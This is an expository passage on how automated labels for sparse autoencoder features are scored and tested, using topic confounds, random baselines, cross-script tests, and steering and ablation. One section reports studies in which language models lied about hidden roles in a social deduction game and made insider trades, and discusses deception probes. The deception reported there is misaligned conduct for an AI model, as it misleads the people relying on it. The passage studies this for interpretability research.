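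Clarity has its own weaknesses. Language models may write about medicine in a cautious style, and if every generated passage contained a hedge, "medical text" would score close to 1. The comparison passages are also random, so "hedged medical claims" would score almost perfectly.

Separate measures also reveal problems that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues examined 1,000 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using existing labels from a labeler trained on descriptions that had scored well in simulation. Many labels with high simulation scores had low Purity. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the whole sample in Clarity and Responsiveness, and were worse in Purity.

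### Filtering out topical labels

A judge can also reject topical labels directly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label from a feature's direction, without any activating text. They found many of Neuronpedia's labels too unreliable to train on, so they had Qwen3-30B filter them in two stages.

The judge sees a label and up to twelve activating passages, with the most active token marked separately from other strongly active tokens. It checks whether the label covers each marked token in context. It also rates how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is, each out of five. To pass, a label must score at least three on both scales and match three-quarters of the passages. The next stage uses eight passages and requires at least four on both scales and seven matches.

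The judge's instructions say "Do not reward explanations that describe only the whole sentence topic" and that similar topics alone are not evidence of consistency. A judge that followed these rules would reject the label "medical text", because "may" and "suggests" are not medical words. Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally consistent with the marked tokens.

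But the judge is given only activating passages. "Hedging words in medical research" would fit every example and might score higher on specificity than "hedging words". The filter might also discard correct labels for features that do encode a topic. If a feature is active on every word of a medical passage, its marked tokens have little in common except the subject, which the judge is instructed not to count.

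SAEVerbalizer's final evaluation is more lenient. A judge compares each new label with the existing Neuronpedia label and accepts it if one concept is a subset of the other or the two are closely associated, so "medical text" and "hedged medical claims" would count as agreeing. The best version reached 56% agreement on a broad sample of features whose existing labels had passed the strictest filter. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove a label correct, because the existing labels also come from activating examples.

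### High scores without a trained model

If a high score proved that an SAE had found concepts the language model learned, features from an untrained model should score much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

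- the normal trained model;
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- the same, but with the trained weights for turning tokens into vectors and back left in place;
- a control, the trained model with a new random vector as input for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

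Llama 3.1 70B labeled and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

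The control helps explain the high scores. A network with random weights still responds somewhat consistently to a given word, as long as the word enters as the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active on "placebo", and the label "the word placebo" will predict its activity well. If the word's vector is different every time, the network's response loses that consistency and the label no longer scores well.

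The features of trained and random models also differed in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "placebo" has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In randomized models it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

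A high average score can't establish that a model has learned the concept in a label. Suppose the labeler saw only the strongest examples of a random network's "placebo" feature and wrote "clinical research". This label would probably do very well in a detection test with random negatives, although a random network has learned nothing about clinical research. It doesn't follow that labels for trained models' features are wrong, or that the features are meaningless. "The word placebo" may be an accurate label even for a feature of a random network.

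Randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the language model gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), simple random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check. Without one, a researcher can't tell how much of a score depends on anything learned.

### The case for cheap scores

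The main argument for these scores is that nobody can study millions of features by hand. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that testing a million features on five passages each with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates were $2,540 and $96,000. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores also agreed moderately well with the simulation score, with a correlation of 0.61.

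EleutherAI proposes using fast scores to choose which features to study with slower methods, such as agents that run experiments. Paulo and colleagues also use the scores to discard bad labels and improve their labeler's settings. These uses are reasonable, because a label that predicts a feature's activity no better than chance is rarely worth keeping, and testing against random negatives is enough to identify one.

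A low score is hard to interpret because either the label or the feature may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes this argument and proposes tests that need no labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that scores on a widely used set of SAE tests can change when only the random draw changes. EleutherAI acknowledges that the labels people consider good may not score best.

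"Medical text" may be a useful label for the hedging feature if someone is sorting documents similar to those in the test, and 0.82 may be a fair measure of how useful it is. But the score would be misleading for someone who wants to know what the feature encodes.

Replacing ten of EleutherAI's twenty random negatives with medical ones would lower the score of "medical text" from 0.82 to 0.58 without any extra calls to the scorer. The embedding score can already be used to find such passages, because it measures how similar each passage is to the label. The label is most likely to fail on the inactive passages that are most similar to it.

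## Does a label hold when topic, wording and meaning are varied separately?

It can be unclear why a feature is inactive on a same-topic negative taken from a corpus. For example, a medical passage without a hedge may also be shorter or less formal than one with a hedge. Researchers who write their own test sentences can change one property, hold the others fixed, and see whether the activation changes. This is a causal test because the researchers control which properties occur together.

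### Four kinds of sentence

The simplest design has four cells, one for each combination of a concept and a topic that may be present or absent. For the hedging feature, the three labels discussed so far make different predictions:

| Test sentence | Hedged | Medical | "medical text" | "hedged medical claims" | "hedged claims" | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce pain. | yes | yes | active | active | active | 1.5 |
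| The drug reduces pain. | no | yes | active | inactive | inactive | 0 |
| The bridge may be sinking. | yes | no | inactive | inactive | active | 1.0 |
| The bridge is sinking. | no | no | inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 |

The feature's ten strongest examples are all of the first kind, on which the labels agree. The second sentence rules out "medical text", and the third rules out "hedged medical claims".

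The averages also show that a medical topic raises the activation from 1.0 to 1.5 if the sentence is hedged and makes no difference otherwise, which supports the label "hedged claims, most strongly in medical text". Twenty sentences of each kind would be enough to detect this difference of 0.5. With the standard deviation of 0.25 from the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is $0.25\sqrt{2/20}\approx 0.08$, about a sixth of the difference itself.

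These sentences can't separate the concept from its usual wording, because both hedged ones contain "may". A researcher could add "You may now sit down", which has the word but no hedge, and "Nobody is sure that the drug works", which has a hedge but not the word. Varying topic, concept and wording independently takes eight combinations. Each needs several sentences, because changing a sentence's topic also changes other things about it, such as its nouns.

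Templeton and colleagues used parts of this design to search for features. They kept features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a set of "negative" prompts. One search, which led to their "unsafe code" feature, compared secure code with vulnerable code, so both groups had the same topic. In another, they asked Claude about itself and removed features that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. This rules out features that respond only to the format of a question. The remaining features included ones related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. A question about another AI system could also have helped, by separating features for the model itself from features for AI in general.

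### The same sentence in two scripts

A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't mention a language, so it implies that the feature is active on text about Olympic athletes in any language the model can process. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this kind of prediction with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so only the letters of a sentence change, while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

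Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 12 of the English paraphrases, 28 of the Russian and 88 of the Serbian. Each sentence also had a random partner, an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, which brought the total to 3,600 texts.

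Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of the 16,384 SAE features in each layer were active at the last token. To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. Averaged over layers, the overlap was:

| What differs between the texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (the two Serbian versions) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
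| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that some features respond to meaning, because the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have little else in common.

For the test of labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Neuronpedia supplied labels for four layers, written by Claude Sonnet. Another language model then discarded the third of the labels that did not clearly describe content, most of which were about form, such as spelling or particular tokens. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence in each layer. The miss rate is the share of pairs whose feature is inactive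 on another version of the sentence:

$$m_c = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k(c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the layer, and $a_k(c)$ is 1 if the feature in pair $k$ is active on version $c$ of its sentence and 0 otherwise.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
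| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. The way features were selected exaggerates this gap, because every feature had already been active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English and Russian tests therefore only reworded text that was known to activate the feature. For this reason, Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

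The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used in the selection. In layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Layer 16 showed no clear difference. Smaller Gemma-3 models showed the same pattern, with ratios of up to 1.33 and 1.18.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large web collection, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian under 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow this order, but the study didn't vary the training text. The same Serbian sentence also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but Karne didn't check whether they also explained the misses.

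The labels are too broad because they omit cases where the features fail to activate. The "Olympic athletes" feature was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. Someone using this feature to monitor Serbian text would not learn of this gap from the label.

However, the miss rate measures the feature more than the label. The label affects which pairs enter the test, but the formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence contains the labeled concept. It is therefore unsurprising that labels from a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, gave almost the same ratio in layer 53 (1.36), or that leaving out the content filter changed little.

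Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the concept was absent, so the miss doesn't contradict the label, but the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions without the concept. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear. Only one person judged the cases, but the result suggests that many labels name only part of what activates the feature.

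Every version of a sentence in the study has the same meaning and therefore the same topic, so the study doesn't test topic directly. In the four-cell design, every translation of "The drug may reduce pain" stays in the first cell. If the hedging feature were active on all the translations, its miss rate would be zero even with the wrong label "medical text". An accurate topic label could also have a high miss rate if the feature responded poorly to Cyrillic. Karne grouped the sentences by subject, and the Cyrillic disadvantage appeared in every group, with ratios of 1.14 to 1.23. This shows that no single subject caused the gap, but it doesn't show whether a label should include a subject.

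The test reads only the last token, so a feature that is active on "skier" in the middle of a sentence counts as a miss if it is inactive at the end. A more general feature may also be active in place of the inactive one, as Karne acknowledges, so the model may still represent the concept.

### Reasoning features and reasoning words

Changing the words while controlling the meaning can show whether a feature depends on particular words. Researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem. The two kinds of text also differ in wording, because worked solutions are full of words such as "wait", "first" and "therefore".

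*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, tests whether such words are enough to activate the features. The team took reasoning text from worked solutions to mathematics problems and from a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning, and ordinary text from the Pile. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activations on reasoning and ordinary text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100.

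Topic may already have influenced this selection, because mathematics problems differ from general web text in subject as well as in reasoning. The two reasoning collections also led to different features, with only 11 to 32 of the top 100 shared in the Gemma-3 models.

The team then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages of 64 tokens. It tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start or spreading them through the passage, and used the one with the largest effect. It called an effect large if d was at least 0.8, medium from 0.5, and small from 0.2. The table gives the number of features in each group for four of the tests:

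| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the main experiments, inserting words had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the features, and a medium or large effect on 29% to 75%. The two Gemma-2 models were much less sensitive, with medium or large effects on only 8% to 20% of features. So the familiar words explain much of the activation of many supposed reasoning features, but how much they explain depends heavily on the model.

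The features from layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B had an average activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Inserting a few words therefore closed almost the whole gap between ordinary and reasoning text, but that gap was modest to begin with. The experiment compared altered passages only with untouched ones. Inserting unrelated words into some passages would have shown how much of the increase came from the words themselves and how much from the interruption.

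Up to 20 features from each experiment that hardly responded to inserted words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what activated each feature, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased those samples without the pattern, and counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind before classifying the feature. It classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as genuine reasoning features.

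One of these features was active on instructions for a bookshelf that included "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It was inactive on a paraphrased division problem that included "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detects first-person planning. This is a better description than "reasoning", but working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably a simple case of reasoning. The test gives a clear result only when text that contains the concept can be clearly separated from text that doesn't.

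A result of 0 out of 248 could also mean that the test is too hard to pass. The same language model proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict, and the team had no known reasoning feature to check that a genuine one would pass. A few counterexamples prove that a label is sometimes wrong, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary text. The paper limits its conclusion to single features selected by comparing activations, and acknowledges that reasoning may be spread over many features.

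It also gives a reason SAEs might learn the words instead of the reasoning. A recurring word can have one stable direction, while reasoning varies over many. Suppose the word has strength 1, and the reasoning has a total strength of about 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda=0.4$, the best reconstruction reduces the strength in every direction by $\lambda/2=0.2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The word keeps a strength of 0.8, but the reasoning keeps only about 1% of its squared strength. A topic that regularly accompanies a varied behavior could have the same advantage. The argument takes the directions as given, so it doesn't prove that real SAEs learn the words instead of the reasoning.

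### Features named after conduct

A label such as "deception" could mean that a feature is active when the model deceives someone, or when the text is about deception. A model can write about deception without deceiving anyone, as in an honest summary of a spy novel. It can also deceive someone in a text about another subject, for example by putting a false sales figure in a business report.

When Templeton and colleagues published features for secrecy, manipulation and "treacherous turns" in 2024, they cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The examples they showed came mostly from dialogue, fiction and online comments. One of the strongest examples for "biding time" was a character waiting years for revenge, and those for "treacherous turns" included a company that adds advertisements once it dominates a market. The sparse autoencoders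 were not trained on any of the conversations between users and an assistant that Anthropic had used to finetune Claude.

Some of these features respond both to a behavior and to discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues report that features can be active on code with security vulnerabilities and also on abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. These features are useful for finding relevant text, but an auditor can't tell from activation alone whether the model is writing a vulnerability or explaining one. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised that such features exist and thought it more interesting to ask when they activate.

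*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this for deception with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden roles. Each model was given an invented game history and the role of secret leader, and the other players asked which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The team then looked at SAE features in a Gemma model. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The game's rules include a law against lying, so the text also mentioned lying. The inactive features may therefore respond to something narrower than "text about deception", perhaps betrayal in stories or false reports in the news.

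This evidence is preliminary. Sample sizes ranged from 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation rates for the features. They also don't compare the lies with honest answers in the same game, so the secrecy feature may respond to hidden roles rather than to lying.

In a separate experiment on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues first set the labels aside and looked for features that distinguished responses in which a model made the trade from refusals. The activations formed visible clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These labels describe the subject and format of the text, though the team interprets the features as part of a pattern of ethical decision-making. The 149 prompts also varied in wording, which could have affected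 both the response and the features.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) provides evidence that such labels can be useful. Berg and colleagues steered deception and roleplay features in Llama 3.3 70B while it answered 817 questions about common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered features in this model, including one with a label used in the first experiment, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", but the model kept lying about its role. Both experiments measured output, so neither establishes whether the features are normally active when the model lies.

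A model may still have information about lying when its features labeled for deception are inactive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained detectors on either the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B or its SAE features. On most datasets, the detectors that used the SAE features together did about as well as those that used the activations, or slightly worse. The information can therefore be spread across many features, none of which needs "deception" in its label.

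Such detectors, called probes, can also confuse conduct with something that accompanies it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that they may learn "deception-related text". Researchers often train a probe by telling a model to be honest in half of the trials and deceptive in the other half. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" then agree:

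$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the share of trials in which the model lies under each instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 95% when told to deceive, the two descriptions agree on 95% of trials. If it always obeys, they agree on every trial, and we can't tell from the data which one the probe has learned.

In a comparison of deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance and the topic of the training text only 2.5%. This suggests that topic is a minor problem for these probes, but they could still depend on the wording of the instructions, which included pairs such as "Always be truthful" and "Always be deceptive". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries to remove such confounders by training a probe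 on elementary facts, including cases where the instruction requires a false answer.

The hidden-role game could provide a similar control for SAE features. A researcher could keep the game history and the question the same but make the model an ordinary member of the side it claims to be on. The model could then give the same answer truthfully, and a feature that responds to lying should be active only when the answer is false.

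## Do steering and ablation confirm names taken from examples?

Changing the input tests what activates a feature. To test what a label says about the feature's effect on output, researchers change the feature itself and measure how the model's predictions change. Names taken from activating text often do badly on such tests. A bad result can mean that the name is wrong, that the feature has little effect, or that it has an effect the name was never meant to describe.

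### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation vector:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+s\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $\alpha$ instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow a procedure from Templeton and colleagues. They compute the SAE's reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, replace $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with $\alpha$, decode the edited list of activations, and add $\mathbf{e}$ back. Since the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels:

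$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\big(\alpha-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Without the error term, the edit would also delete whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and that deletion could itself change the output.

Zero-ablation is clamping with $\alpha=0$, so it subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Mean-ablation sets the activation to a reference average.

Zero-ablation has no effect where a feature is already inactive, so it tests whether the model uses the feature on text that activates it. Steering works on any text and tests what the feature can make the model do, including on text where the feature is normally inactive.

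Steering and ablation can both separate the labels for the hedging feature. If the feature promotes cautious wording, ablating it in a hedged medical passage should make "may" less likely without changing the probability of "patients". Steering with it while the model writes about a bridge should add "may" and "appears" rather than "dose". But if the feature responds to hedges without promoting them, it would fail both tests even though "hedged claims" correctly describes what activates it.

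### Why a good detector can be a weak cause

As Liu and Deng put it, an SAE feature's encoder weights read from the residual stream and its decoder weights write to it. Max-activating examples show what the encoder reads, but the feature's effect on the output depends on the decoder direction and on what later layers do with it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, these roles change with depth. Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens, and its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In early layers, many features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none matched a group of output tokens. By the final layer, more than half matched a group of output tokens.

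They then ablated features whose decoder directions did point to such a group, along with comparison features of similar size that were active at the same position but had no such group. Depending on the layer, the median change in the associated token's score was 0.8 to 7.1 for the features with a group and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. A feature with little effect on tokens may still matter elsewhere. Some features mainly influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and ablating those changed the attention far more than ablating comparison features did.

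Correlation can also mislead when the feature itself has no effect. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are equal on every text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this example to illustrate a general result. For an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations $H$ on a prompt, they define the average first-order effect on an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the right answer, as

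$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

This $\alpha$ is an effect, not a clamping value. To show that ordinary text does not determine it, Guo and colleagues compare $F$ with another possible response:

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^{\top}(x-x_1)$$

Here $x_1$ is one observed activation vector, and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors. The added term is therefore zero on all observed text, so both responses give the same outputs there, but their slopes along $\zeta$ can differ by any amount. Unless the average edit stays within the directions in which the observed vectors vary, activation data can't determine even whether the edit raises or lowers the output.

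A label written from activating passages has the same limitation because it uses only such data. Someone with access to the model can avoid this limitation by computing the gradient $\nabla F$, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

Guo and colleagues ablated features one at a time in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. They chose the features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change 91% to 97% of the time, while a linear probe fitted to the activations was right only 17% to 35% of the time.

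The probe's result looks worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, where many of the features were never active, so it often predicted no change. The features it missed still affected the answer from earlier positions.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to find effective ones. In one example, picked after the results were known, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

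### Neuron labels under both kinds of test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an observational test and an interventional test of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. The observational test used 300 neurons, chosen at random from about 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote sentences containing them. The experimenters also searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label.

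The labels tested were among OpenAI's best. On average, 64% of the strings that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fit its label. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Randomly paired neurons and labels had almost no overlap, so the labels did contain information.

The simulation score missed such errors because it used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages, which is unlikely in any large corpus.

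The interventional test checked whether neurons carry the concept their labels name. In one version, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but a neuron is given the value it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". The team grouped neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, and swapped the values of many neurons at once, starting with those whose labels had the highest scores.

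On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as randomly chosen ones, though neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens did much better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

So the activations contained useful causal information that was missing from the labels. This doesn't contradict the result of Guo and colleagues, because the neuron study changed large groups of neurons, chosen by their response to the tokens the task depended on. It found no task in which changing a single neuron affected the answer. A correct label could therefore fail this test only because the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons.

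### Scoring a label by the text it helps explain

Paulo and colleagues developed a test for labels that describe effects. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature steered. A scorer then measures how much more probable the label becomes after reading the steered text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{steered text})-\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

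A strong enough intervention on a feature can make the model repeat one word. That output is easy to describe regardless of what the feature normally does, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

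In one study of features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, labels for trained SAE features scored higher than labels for features of a random SAE or labels assigned to the wrong features. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fit the text that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite this as evidence that labels based on activating text correlate negatively with a feature's causal role. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two scores rated different labels for each feature. Fuzzing scored a label based on activating text, while the intervention score rated a label based on steered output. The correlation therefore shows that features whose inputs were hard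 to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. It doesn't measure how well a label based on activating text predicts the output.

### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both kinds of label on the same features. They wrote output-based labels in two ways:

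- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, $\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$. A labeler reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
- **Token change** clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the labeler the tokens whose scores change most.

Vocabulary projection uses no text, so the topics in a labeling corpus can't bias it. Topics can still affect it through SAE training. If the SAE has mixed part of the medical direction into the hedging feature, "patients" might appear among the promoted tokens along with "may".

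The input test checked whether five sentences written to fit a label activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones. In the output test, a judge read three sets of generated text and had to pick the one that matched the label. One set came from steering the labeled feature and the other two from steering random features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For SAE features and neurons in four models, activation-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Giving the labeler both kinds of evidence usually improved scores on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10%. The main exception was an activation-based method that stayed slightly ahead of the combined labels on the input test. It generated several labels and kept the one with the best simulation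 score.

Both tests can pass a label that wrongly includes a topic. At the hedging rate assumed earlier, five sentences written for "medical text" would include at least one hedge 67% of the time, and one hedge would usually be enough for the label to pass the input test. The output test has the same weakness as random negatives. If steering added hedges to text on many subjects, the judge would still match "hedged medical claims" to that text, because the two random features would probably produce nothing similar.

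Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features and sorted them by how the two labels were related:

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features may be lower. The 23% of features with a more general output-based label are natural candidates for topical confounding, since their examples may have come from only one of the subjects the feature applies to.

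Labels that seem to combine are harder to interpret. One feature's activation-based label was about political events and milestones, and its output-based label was about days, weeks and months. The feature may promote expressions of time only in political news, or it may promote them everywhere, with political news supplying the strongest examples because it is full of dates. Both accounts fit both labels, so a researcher would have to test the feature on expressions of time in other text, such as articles about gardening or football, to choose between them.

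Output-based labels can also help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's sample and built prompts from the tokens and labels that the output methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In most cases, the successful prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by one token.

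### Input scores and output scores

To find features that are good for steering, Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores that don't depend on a label. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 highest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary projection.

The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also in $\ell$. It is high for a feature that is active on "primary" and whose direction also points to "primary". The output score measures whether steering really promotes the tokens in $\ell$. The model reads "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the feature. For each run, Arad and colleagues take the token $\ell^*$ from the list that ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and calculate

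$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*),\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in early layers and close to zero in late ones, while output scores showed the opposite pattern. Features in middle layers scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both. The "primary" feature, in layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had little effect until the model's output broke down into repetitions of "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22, which had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, led the model to write coherently about a girl's hair.

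Timing sometimes explains this split. A feature in a late layer that promotes "hair" should be active just before "hair" appears, perhaps on "her". Its input score would then be zero, even though the label "text about hair" might describe its examples and its effect equally well. An activation-based label can therefore be correct despite a low input score, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the label predicts the output.

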